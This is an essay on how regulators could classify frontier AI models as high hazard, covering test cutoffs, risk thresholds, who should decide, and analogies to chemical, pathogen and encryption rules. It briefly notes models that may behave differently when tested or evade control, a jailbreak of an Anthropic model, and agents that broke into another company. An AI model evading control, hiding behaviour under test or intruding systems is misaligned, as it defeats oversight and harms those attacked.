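No cutoff score will put every model in the right class. Suppose a regulator tests 60 models, ten of which are dangerous. With a high cutoff, it flags nine of the dangerous models and ten of the 50 harmless ones. With a lower cutoff, it flags all ten dangerous models and 20 harmless ones. The lower cutoff catches one more dangerous model but requires 11 more reviews, which cost developers $27.5 million at $2.5 million each. This is worth paying if an undetected dangerous model would cause more than $27.5 million of harm on average, although a full calculation would also include the cost of delaying useful products.

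When industry funds the regulator, developers lose money if a safe model is classified as dangerous, while the public suffers most of the harm if a dangerous model is classified as safe. Developers therefore have a financial reason to argue for raising the score at which a model counts as dangerous, even if they think the test is accurate.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends adding a safety margin and erring on the side of safety when evidence is limited. For example, a regulator that considered a 50% success rate dangerous might put models in the high-hazard class at 30%. The margin also has to cover progress between tests. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend.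 At that rate, a margin of one doubling would last less than five months.

The right margin depends partly on whether the developer can undo a release. If a company runs a model on its own servers and a later trial finds it more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten the safeguards. METR thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable in that case, if misuse is unlikely. A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so a regulator has good reason to use a lower pass mark for models whose weights will be published.

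### What risk estimates add

A capability test measures a model's hazard, but the risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model, what else they could use, and how well potential victims can defend themselves. A risk threshold limits that risk directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

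Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds. Suppose that criminals attempt 1,000 network break-ins a year that a model could help with. Without the model, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. If the model raises the success rate to 3%, it adds ten successful attacks and $50 million of damage a year. A regulator that would accept at most $20 million of extra damage could allow a rise of only 0.4 percentage points. Testers would then look for the score on a simulated network that corresponds to that rise.

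This calculation gives a reason for the pass mark and lets people argue about each assumption separately. It also shows how uncertain the damage estimate is. With 5,000 attempts instead of 1,000, the same model would add $250 million of damage, and nobody knows exactly how a score on The Last Ones translates into success against real companies. Koessler and colleagues accept that AI risk estimates are still highly unreliable, and that developers have an incentive to make the estimates artificially low if they are judged on them. They therefore recommend basing decisions mainly on capability thresholds, with risk estimates as one consideration among several.

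*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts convened by the University of Oxford, gives numerical estimates a larger role. It recommends sorting AI systems by expected harm wherever that can be estimated. Cybersecurity suits this approach because companies already report many attacks, which provides a baseline. Small harms should also appear before large ones, since attackers will exploit weak systems first. For harms that are too difficult to estimate, the memo suggests tiers based on representative scenarios, or on capability where even scenarios do not work.

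Expert forecasts can fill some gaps in biology, where large attacks are too rare to provide a baseline. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Respondents predicted the laboratory trial's results, then updated their views on biological risk after learning the outcome. A regulator could use surveys like this to judge what a trial result implies for risk, but cautiously, because experts and forecasters in a survey that accompanied the trial predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, both far too high.

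### Where classification by capability works now

Hacking is the best candidate for a dangerous capability that can be measured well enough to classify a model. Testers can build a network, let a model attack it and see whether the attack succeeds, so the test closely resembles the harm. A regulator could already put a model in the high-hazard class for taking over a small, undefended network, provided the tests used several networks and far more than ten attempts. The regulator could not yet apply a higher threshold such as OpenAI's Critical level, which involves well-defended systems, because AISI's published simulations had no defenders, though AISI plans to add them.

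In biology, a regulator can classify models only as a precaution. Computer-based tests used to show that models lacked the knowledge to be dangerous, but models now outperform experts on most of them, according to METR. A test that almost every frontier model passes can justify basic safeguards for all of them, but it can't identify the few that need stricter ones. The laboratory trial was too small and too old to show which models those are. A regulator could classify models provisionally with the computer-based tests and revise their classes when results from newer trials are available.

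The time-horizon estimates for Sol are too uncertain to support a legal classification based on its ability to speed up AI research. In an appeal, the developer could cite an estimate of 11 hours and the regulator one of 270 hours, both from the same set of attempts. Time horizons can still help a regulator choose which models to examine more closely.

Loss of human control is the danger least suited to this method, because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, and a model may behave differently when tested. A regulator could reasonably put a model in the high-hazard class because it has the skills to evade control, but should not exclude a model from that class merely because it behaved well in a test.

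## Who should decide that a model is high hazard?

However good capability tests become, somebody has to set the threshold, run the tests, choose how to score them and settle the borderline cases.

The decision could go to the developer, an industry body, a government acting case by case, or a regulator working under a statute. Courts can review some of these decisions.

| Decider | Knowledge of the model | Incentive | Speed | Accountability and appeal |
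|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The best, and the earliest | Avoid costly safeguards, but also avoid a disaster | Days | Its own board; outsiders have no appeal |
| Industry body | Good, partly borrowed from members | Keep members' costs low and rivals' costs high | Weeks | Its members, and a supervisor if it has one |
| Government, case by case | Whatever developers and testers share | Security, and the politics of the moment | Hours | Elected leaders; appeal may be very limited |
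| Regulator under statute | Good, if it can demand access | Avoid blame for a missed danger | Months | The legislature and the courts |
| Court | Only the evidence that the parties bring | Little stake in the result | Weeks for a temporary order, years for a judgment | A higher court |

### The developer

OpenAI classified its own model, GPT-6 Astra, in the summer of 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at that level and limited access to the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The version it began to release two days later refuses advanced hacking requests.

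OpenAI had the model first, so no outside body could have acted on a suspicion that early. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

The designation delayed some work and restricted what OpenAI could sell, so a developer will sometimes classify a model against its short-term interest. But this is weak evidence that developers can be trusted with the decision, because the release began almost at once and a Critical rating also advertises the model's capabilities. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny because its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Moreover, outsiders rarely hear about models that a developer tested and decided not to classify.

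A developer can also keep its classes and change what they require. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for a model's capabilities. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

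A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace. The new policy also commits Anthropic to publishing risk reports and safety roadmaps, so outsiders can see more of its reasoning. But the old pledge was most valuable in a close race, when a developer has the most to lose by stopping, and it no longer applies in that case. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and justify any material change to its safety framework within 30 days, but nobody outside the company has to approve the change.

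### An industry body

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would choose the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment. 李 reports that the authority's standards might later apply to Meta and the open-source developers left out of the first round if their models reached the threshold.

The authority could probably attract people who understand the tests. The group had considered Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the US government's testing centre, CAISI, as scientific advisers, though it had not yet approached everybody on its list. But the field is so small that experts with no connection to a developer are hard to find. Christiano, for example, also sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

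Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, draws partly on the history of credit ratings to accuse the large developers of forming a cartel. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he recalls that in 1975 the SEC needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules, so it designated three rating firms. It never published the criteria for joining them. The firms charged the companies whose bonds they rated, and 25 years later there were still only three. They later gave their highest rating to securities backed by risky mortgages, which helped cause the 2008 financial crisis.

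The SEC recognised several other firms over those years, but mergers brought the number back to three. In 2006 Congress created an open registration procedure, which made it easier to become a recognised agency, but bond issuers still chose and paid the agency that rated them. An AI body could likewise publish fair entry criteria and still produce lenient ratings.

Cohere competes with the companies Gomez criticises, so he also has an interest in the outcome. But Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that he wants solutions to come from the public and government, in consultation with industry.

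Sam Altman of OpenAI defended cooperation two days after Gomez's essay. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes him as saying that companies should coordinate to "make sure we have enough time to do this safely". This is a reason for competitors to cooperate, but it doesn't answer Gomez's question about who writes the rules.

Hassabis had given a better answer in July, because his plan exempts models below the frontier. A start-up would have no testing duties until it built a model comparable to the large companies' models. It could then become a Frontier Lab like them.

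Even so, the people who choose the benchmarks can favour their own companies. Suppose a founding member sells a cheap model that completes a simulated attack in 48% of attempts, and a rival gives away a model that completes it in 52%. A seemingly neutral threshold of 50% would send only the rival's model for review. The body could reduce this problem by fixing the threshold before anyone sees the scores, but it would be harder to stop members from choosing a type of test on which they expect their own models to score low.

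A voluntary body may also struggle to enforce a classification that a member dislikes. TechCentral cites Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, who calls the outcome of voluntary compliance "a suggestion, not a standard". He says comparable international bodies in finance worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

### A government acting case by case

In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models days after their launch. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most advanced model, and Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for public use. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reports that the company had less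 than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, presumably because it could not check everyone's nationality in that time.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government gave no specific details of its national security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (2026) identifies Amazon as the partner that found it. In Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers simply asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and the model found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that less capable rival models could do the same.

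Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks. When legislators asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global. The government may have had good technical evidence, but Anthropic did not receive it with the order.

HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for interim controls on emerging technologies. He used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence.

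Export controls usually work from a list, much as Britain's COMAH rules for chemical sites do. An exporter looks up a product's classification number to see whether it needs a licence. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the department could in principle have classified the models this way, but it named Anthropic's two models instead. If Anthropic was right that its rivals' models had the same ability, those models remained on sale because the department had not named them in a letter. The essay also questions whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as an export.

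The restrictions ended almost as informally. In late June the department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to selected organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote to the company that his officials had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented", according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Diversion means that a product reaches someone who should not have it. He said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but he did not say which test the model had failed in June or passed since. On 1 July Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted American organisations only.

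A government can act within hours, which would be valuable if a model were helping criminals attack hospitals. But without a published threshold, Anthropic had to negotiate to find out what would satisfy the government, and other developers could not tell whether they might be next. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, and OpenAI objected to making that kind of process the long-term default. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that officials could now use export controls against any company "that becomes inconvenient", TechCentral reports.

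Anthropic also had little chance of a quick appeal. The 2018 act exempts most export control decisions from the usual process for challenging US government agencies in court, although a company can still argue that a decision violates the constitution.

Even with a new regulator, the government would keep this power unless Congress also changed the export laws. Congress could reserve it for emergencies and make each order expire after 30 days unless the government published a description of the danger, the evidence it could safely release, and what the developer had to fix. The Fable 5 order lasted 18 days, so it would not have reached that limit.

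### A regulator under statute

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission makes the final decision, but its scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to a model they suspect of meeting the conditions for systemic risk or posing a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The panel has to give its reasons and describe the relevant facts.

The panel can alert the Commission to a model but cannot designate it. After an alert, the Commission can ask the developer for documents. If these are not enough, it can require access to the model and either test it or appoint independent experts to do so. Experts can therefore raise a concern that the developer would prefer to ignore, but an official body has to justify the classification.

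A developer has several chances to contest it:

- It can argue its case when it notifies the Commission that a model has crossed the compute threshold.
- Six months after the Commission designates a model, the developer can ask for a reassessment. It needs objective, detailed and new reasons, and if the Commission keeps the designation, it has to wait another six months to ask again.
- It can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, normally within two months.

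Six months is a long time in AI development, but a designated model can stay on the market. A developer that turns out to be right loses the money it spent on unnecessary tests and paperwork, which is much less than Anthropic lost when it had to switch off two models.

A regulator has its own reasons to designate too many models as high hazard. The public will blame it for a disaster involving a model it left out, while only the developer notices when it includes a harmless one. An hourly service fee could make this worse, because each new designation would bring work the regulator could bill for. A levy that raises a fixed budget would not, because the regulator's income wouldn't depend on how many models it designates.

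A legislature could set the threshold itself, but *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that agencies have more expertise and can update a definition more quickly. A definition in a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court. The paper suggests combining the two approaches, with a general definition in the statute and a more detailed one that an agency can update. The choice between statute and agency matters particularly in the US, where courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law as they once did.

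### What courts can check

Two cases about online services show how courts treat a company that objects to its classification. The first concerns Zalando, a German fashion retailer that the European Commission designated a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act in April 2023. This class is for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Zalando sells its own stock and lets other shops sell on its site. Only the second activity makes it a platform under the act. About 83 million people used the site each month, but Zalando estimated that only about 31 million should count, based on the other shops' share of its sales. The General Court rejected its challenge in September 2025, holding that the Commission was entitled to count all 83 million because Zalando could not identify which users had seen the other shops' products.

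The same principle would help an AI regulator. If a developer claims that its model cannot carry out an attack but has kept no good records of its tests, the regulator should be able to classify the model as high hazard without first proving that it can. This would give developers a reason to test thoroughly even when they expect to dislike the result.

The second case was about the threshold itself. Britain's Online Safety Act puts some large services in Category 1, which has the strictest duties. Ministers set the thresholds in 2025 after advice from Ofcom. One covers any service that has more than 7 million monthly British users, recommends content by algorithm, and lets users forward or share posts. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued that this threshold was too broad. It feared that rules written for social networks would force it to verify the identities of volunteer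 editors, some of whom could be in danger if their names became known.

The High Court dismissed the challenge in August 2025, when Ofcom had not yet decided whether Wikipedia belonged in Category 1. But the judge said his ruling did not give Ofcom and ministers permission to impose rules that would significantly impede Wikipedia. If the duties made it impossible for Wikipedia to operate, ministers might have to change the regulations or exempt it, and Wikimedia could return to court.

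Both companies lost, but the right to sue still had some value. Zalando got a reasoned answer on how to count users, and the court in Wikimedia's case gave a warning that may influence Ofcom's later decision. A week after the Zalando judgment, the General Court ruled against the European Commission in the dispute over Meta's and TikTok's fees.

Judges are well placed to decide whether a regulator followed the law and gave adequate reasons, but less well placed to decide whether a 30% success rate on a simulated network makes a model dangerous. They would probably defer to the regulator on that question if it had explained its choice.

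Court challenges are also slow. Zalando waited more than two years for its judgment. In that time, an AI developer would have replaced the disputed model several times. Temporary orders are faster. In March 2026 the US defence secretary labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, in a dispute separate from the one over Fable 5. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts. News Anyway reports that an appeals court refused in April to suspend the label, while a judge in the other court paused it. A company can get a temporary decision within weeks, but the outcome may depend on which court it asks.

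### Thomas's division of labour

Thomas would let the supervisor control the threshold and the self-regulatory organisation only advise on it, because the threshold determines who pays and who votes. The supervisor would start with a threshold based on training compute and eventually replace it with a test of capability.

Thomas is right that the founders should not decide who belongs to their own organization. But he expects any supervisor to follow the politics of the party in power, and his design gives the supervisor, the more political of the two bodies, one of the most politically sensitive decisions. An administration could use the threshold to burden a company it disliked or exempt one it favoured.

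Some of his other safeguards would help if they also applied to the threshold. He would require the supervisor to give reasons, stay within statutory limits and face judicial review when it writes or edits a rule. He also wants public comment when it requests a rule from the organisation. A supervisor that had to follow the same steps before changing the threshold could not easily aim it at one company. The supervisor's power to designate individual companies needs similar limits, or an administration could extend it to companies that are not evading the rules.

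A threshold based on capability is harder for the supervisor to control, because the organisation's technical staff would design the tests. Suppose the supervisor sets the threshold at taking over a simulated company network in half of all attempts. If the organisation then adds better defences to the simulation, fewer models will be classified as high hazard, without any decision by the supervisor. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to approve the test as well, including the tools and number of attempts allowed.

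Thomas separates the staff who design tests from the staff who audit developers, so that the people who find a violation did not write the test. But the supervisor would set the threshold, designate some companies and hear appeals from the organisation's decisions. A developer that objected to the threshold would be appealing to the body that set it. These appeals should go straight to a court, or to a tribunal independent of the supervisor.

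### Splitting the test, the threshold and the decision

Dividing the work among three parties would be safer still. The supervisor would set the threshold and approve the test before anyone saw the results. Evaluators whom the developer did not choose would run the test and report a score, with an estimate of its uncertainty. A separate panel of officials would then decide whether the model belonged in the high-hazard class, and publish its reasons.

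The main benefit of separating these tasks is that nobody could adjust one to get the result they wanted from another. If the same officials set the threshold and made the decision, they could lower the threshold from 50% to 45% after a company they disliked scored 47%. If evaluators made the decision, they might interpret an ambiguous score in whichever way was least likely to upset a future employer. COMAH already separates some of these tasks, since legislators set the threshold quantities before an operator weighs its chemicals.

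The best objection to this separation is that a capability threshold has no meaning apart from its test. Ten tonnes of chlorine is the same amount on any accurate scale, but a 50% success rate depends on the network, the tools and the tester's skill. Evaluators are the people who understand these details. A supervisor who didn't would either approve whatever they proposed, making the separation a formality, or choose a pass mark that made little sense. There are also few such experts, and dividing them among three bodies could leave each with too few.

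This is a good reason for evaluators to advise on the threshold and for the supervisor to employ some experts of its own, but a weaker reason to let evaluators decide. The supervisor can publish the evaluators' advice and fix the details of the test in advance, so that developers and outside researchers can point out mistakes before the test is applied to any particular model.

Dividing the work would also take time. OpenAI could restrict Astra on a mere suspicion because it needed nobody's agreement. A regulator could keep that speed by provisionally putting a model in the high-hazard class as soon as either the developer or the evaluators raised a concern, and allowing only the panel to remove it.

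Suppose the developer would flag 70% of dangerous models, the evaluators would flag 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If either can trigger the classification, they catch 94% of the dangerous models, compared with 56% if both have to agree. In practice the gain would be smaller, because developers and evaluators who use similar tools will often miss the same models.

The provisional rule would also produce more false alarms. If the developer wrongly flags 5% of harmless models and the evaluators 10%, the rule would classify about 14.5% of harmless models as high hazard, compared with 0.5% if both must agree. To limit the damage, the classification would lapse if the panel did not confirm it within, say, 30 days, unless the developer had caused the delay by withholding information.

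## Do hazard judgements made for chemicals and reactors carry over to information?

Britain's COMAH rules for chemical sites are an attractive model for AI because they leave little to argue about. Legislators publish a list of substances and quantities, and operators compare their tanks with it. But classifying by quantity depends on four assumptions about the hazard:

- It is in one place.
- It grows with the amount.
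- An inspector can count it.
- The operator can remove it.

*The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* rely on all four assumptions. They define an establishment as the whole location under one operator's control, set its tier by tonnage, and require the operator to declare how much it holds and give notice before closing the site permanently. Nuclear regulation relies on similar assumptions. The US can charge an annual fee per reactor because a reactor stays where its owner built it.

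Much of the danger from AI lies in information (knowledge, code or model weights) that people can copy at almost no cost.

### Testing the assumptions on a file

Model weights are a file that can be copied to many places. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. A developer may keep copies in several countries, so for a closed model the regulator would look for a single holder instead of a single place. Dangerous knowledge has no single holder once it is in libraries and people's heads.

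Twenty tonnes of chlorine can poison more people than ten tonnes can, but a second copy of a model on the same server adds almost nothing to the danger. The number of people who can use the model matters much more. Suppose each user has a one-in-1,000 chance of attempting an attack each year, independently of the others. With 100 users, the chance of at least one attempt is about 10%, and with 1,000 users it is about 63%. Computing power matters too, because a criminal with enough chips can run many copies of a hacking model against many companies at once. The danger therefore grows with access and computing power, and an inspector can't measure either by examining the model file.

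Counting copies is also difficult. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing afterwards, as it would be if someone stole a cylinder of chlorine. An inspector can check a developer's security and access logs, but cannot prove that nobody made another copy.

A developer can remove the hazard of a closed model by deleting every copy, at least until somebody trains a similar one. It can also cut off customers' access, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026, because customers never had the weights. But nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, or make readers forget a published method.

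Information also differs from chemicals in how it causes harm. COMAH's definition of a major accident involves "uncontrolled developments in the course of the operation", such as a valve failing without anyone intending harm. Model weights do nothing until somebody runs them, so the risk depends partly on the intentions of people the regulator does not know. The main exception is a model that causes harm while running without anyone directing it to, which is closer to an industrial accident.

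A model that can find software flaws for attackers can also help companies repair them, whereas a tank of chlorine does not protect its neighbours from a chlorine leak. Anderljung and colleagues note that such models could ultimately benefit defenders more than attackers, if defenders find and fix flaws more effectively than attackers exploit them. A high-hazard classification that kept a model from everyone could therefore leave companies more exposed, particularly if criminals already had a similar model. It would be better to give defenders access first, an option that has no equivalent in COMAH.

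### Bostrom's types of information hazard

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) catalogues the ways knowledge can be dangerous. He defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes harm from false information, so it does not cover a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice.

Bostrom distinguishes six ways in which information can pass from one person to another, and three of them matter most for AI models:

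- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. Model weights fit here, since whoever has the file has the ability.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. Physicists who knew that fission could produce a bomb had much of the guidance they needed. A developer that shows a model taking over a network likewise tells its rivals that they can probably build one too.
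- An attention hazard comes from pointing out an especially potent possibility, even if it is already public. An announcement that one free model is the best at virology would save a terrorist from having to compare them.

The other three concern bad role models, what a message reveals about its sender, and vivid presentation. They have little to do with classifying models.

Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effects. An "enemy hazard" arises when an adversary becomes stronger by obtaining information, for example by stealing weights. An "information infrastructure misuse hazard" arises when a system works as intended but helps someone do harm, as when a criminal uses a commercial model. In an "artificial intelligence hazard", the threat comes from the program's own cognitive sophistication. A "development hazard" comes from progress in a field, whoever makes it.

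These types need different controls. Good security can protect a model's weights, but not the idea that such a model is possible. Limits on customers reduce misuse, but may do little about a model that acts on its own. A regulator can also create attention hazards itself. If an AI version of COMAH's public register of sites named the models that can help to make a virus, it would help people who want to misuse them. Secrecy can draw attention too, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may conclude that it is valuable. A register could give each model's class and the general kind of danger, but leave out the tasks on which the model did best.

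Bostrom set out to describe these hazards. He did not estimate how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of information. His types can help a regulator decide what to look for, but not where to set a threshold. Earlier attempts to classify information are better evidence for that decision.

### Pathogens by name or by sequence

The United States keeps a list of bacteria, viruses, fungi and toxins that could be used as weapons, which it calls "Select Agents". A laboratory that holds one must have physical security and an inventory, and the FBI checks the background of everyone with access. Breaking the rules can mean up to ten years in prison. The system relies on a chain of custody, in which a named culture passes from a registered sender to a registered recipient.

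DNA synthesis weakens that chain, because a laboratory can build a virus from its published sequence without obtaining a sample. In 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, asked whether regulators could replace the list of names with properties predicted from genetic sequences. A US National Research Council committee answered in *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010).

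The committee considered it feasible to decide whether a new sequence belongs to a known family. A regulator would list the parts that make up each agent and specify how closely each part has to match. But the committee judged that predicting from an unfamiliar sequence whether the organism would be dangerous was impossible at the time, and might remain so for decades or more than a century.

Predicting biological function from a genome is easiest for a single protein, harder for a group of proteins that work together, and harder still for a whole organism in a controlled environment. It is hardest for an organism interacting with others in nature, where the ability to infect people and spread between them appears. No single trait makes a microbe dangerous, since a deadly one may spread poorly and one that spreads easily may cause only mild illness. The Select Agent list also reflects matters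 that no genome contains, such as economic impact and whether a treatment exists. The National Research Council therefore called Select Agent status "a policy designation" and concluded that the only reliable guide to an agent's danger was actual experience with it.

The report is 16 years old and predates today's AI tools for biology, so its timetable deserves less weight than its reasoning, which applies quite well to AI models. A regulator can check whether a file is a copy or close variant of a known model, but it cannot determine an unfamiliar model's abilities from its weights. However, it can gain experience much more easily than biologists can, because testers can let a model attack a simulated network a hundred times, while nobody can ethically release a new virus to see how it spreads.

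The committee also warned that "prediction and design go hand in hand". A program that could recognise a dangerous genome would help somebody to design one. The committee was uncomfortable with research whose only purpose was to improve the list. A good set of hacking tests has the same problem, because a developer can use the scores to train a model to hack better. AI regulators can't avoid writing tests, since they have little other evidence, but they should protect the tests almost as carefully as the models.

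The committee described a "yellow flag" database of sequences of concern, which would supplement the legal list and which scientists could update as evidence came in. An AI regulator could keep a similar watch list of models that show worrying signs but have not reached a threshold. Because the list would carry no legal duties, the regulator could add and remove models quickly.

### The H5N1 papers

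In late 2011 two research teams had papers ready on H5N1, a bird flu that can kill people but had not spread easily between them. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had found mutations that let the virus pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu might spread in people. NSABB, a US advisory board, recommended publishing the main findings without the details needed to recreate the virus. Only selected scientists would have received the full versions, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. The advice was not binding, but the National Institutes of Health, which had funded the work, agreed with it, and the journals *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

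The board changed its mind in March 2012. By then the researchers had presented more data at a World Health Organization meeting and revised their papers, and the board had arranged a classified security briefing. It recommended Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously and the findings of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and explained the split in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012):

- The majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They expected the findings to help countries track the virus and choose vaccines, and worried that withholding them would damage international cooperation.
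- The minority thought Fouchier's altered viruses seemed as dangerous as the original strain, and that the paper would directly enable misuse. They doubted the benefits, because natural viruses might evolve differently and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

The papers had changed, so the reversal does not prove that the first advice was wrong. The vote is more revealing because all eighteen advisers had the same manuscripts and briefings, and a third of them still disagreed with the rest about what the information would let somebody do. Inspectors at a chemical site rarely disagree about whether a tank holds 10 tonnes of chlorine.

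Both sides wanted a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate need for them, but no workable system existed. AI developers already have such a system for closed models, which makes these models easier to control in this respect than a scientific paper. They can let a vetted hospital or laboratory use a model on the developer's servers without handing over the weights, and can stop the access later.

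NSABB also thought reviewers should look for such dangers early in a project, before anyone writes a paper. A US policy issued that March required checks on federally funded work with the riskiest pathogens, at the start and during the research. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the government wrote a new policy. His order defined such research mainly by its outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, so it did not depend on a list of organisms.

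The 2012 policy applied to researchers through their grants. The largest AI developers pay for their research with private money, so a similar duty to review a model during training would need a law.

### Encryption and the length of a key

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. The US long treated encryption software as a munition because it could hide messages from American intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the government gradually lifted most of its restrictions on exporting the software.

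Export controls on encryption used key length much as COMAH uses tonnage, as a limit that companies could check for themselves. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit one. Officials generally allowed exports of commercial products with 40-bit keys.

The government soon had to loosen the limit. In 1996 it allowed 56-bit exports if the manufacturer agreed to develop a system that would let investigators recover the key, and in 1998 it dropped that condition. By January 2000 companies could sell encryption of any strength to almost any private customer outside seven countries, usually after a technical review. American companies had argued that foreign rivals were selling strong encryption anyway, and that the limits left legitimate users without good protection.

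A compute threshold could become outdated for the same reason, as more developers learn to build equally capable models. But encryption is mainly a defensive tool, and banks and shops needed it to protect payments. There would be a weaker case for relaxing controls on a model that helped attackers much more than defenders.

Officials also had to decide what form of information to control. The State Department let a man named Karn export a book that contained encryption code, but not a diskette with the same code. Under President Clinton's 1996 order, the controls applied because of the software's "functional capacity", regardless of its value as information. Anyone could type the printed code into a computer, but doing so takes effort and some skill, so the distinction is less absurd than it sounds. It makes more sense for AI, because a model can carry out an attack on a network, while a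 hacking textbook can only explain how to do it.

Courts disagreed about whether the controls violated freedom of speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that they did, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, the process had no firm deadlines, and applicants who were refused could not go to court. The appeals court later withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, but that judges should also consider what the code can do. Model weights may have less protection, since programmers read source code to learn from it and people do not read weights that way. Still, an American licensing system for releasing weights would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it had published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal.

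The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control Regulations* (January 2000) also let programmers post encryption source code publicly online without a review. They only had to send the government a copy or the web address, which the bureau expected to take five minutes. People who later used the code did not have to notify anyone, so the government had a record of what was available but no longer controlled where it went.

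### The hydrogen bomb article

In March 1979 the US government asked a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine said the information was already public. The government replied that public facts can become dangerous when somebody puts them together. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, sided with the government. He found that some ideas in the article were not public, and added that even public facts take skill to select and combine.

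This resembles COMAH's aggregation rule, under which several small stocks of chemicals can add up to a major hazard. But an operator can add fractions of a threshold, and the judge had only conflicting expert opinions. The point matters for AI because a model may help most by picking out the ten useful papers among thousands. An evaluator who dismissed every answer already in a textbook would miss that help.

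Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner by showing it which approaches to skip. He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry. Time saved is a useful measure of an informational hazard, and evaluators could apply it to a model by comparing how long a task takes with and without the model.

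He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would violate the freedom of the press, which a later court could correct, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. He therefore granted the order, though he acknowledged that informed and patriotic experts disagreed completely about the danger.

According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, the government gave up on the order after other newspapers published the secret information, and the article appeared that November. The judge's reasoning suggests that this did less damage than he feared because a reader still needed industrial capacity to build a bomb. Someone making a biological virus also needs a laboratory and some skill, but a hacker needs only a computer, so a leaked hacking model would do harm sooner.

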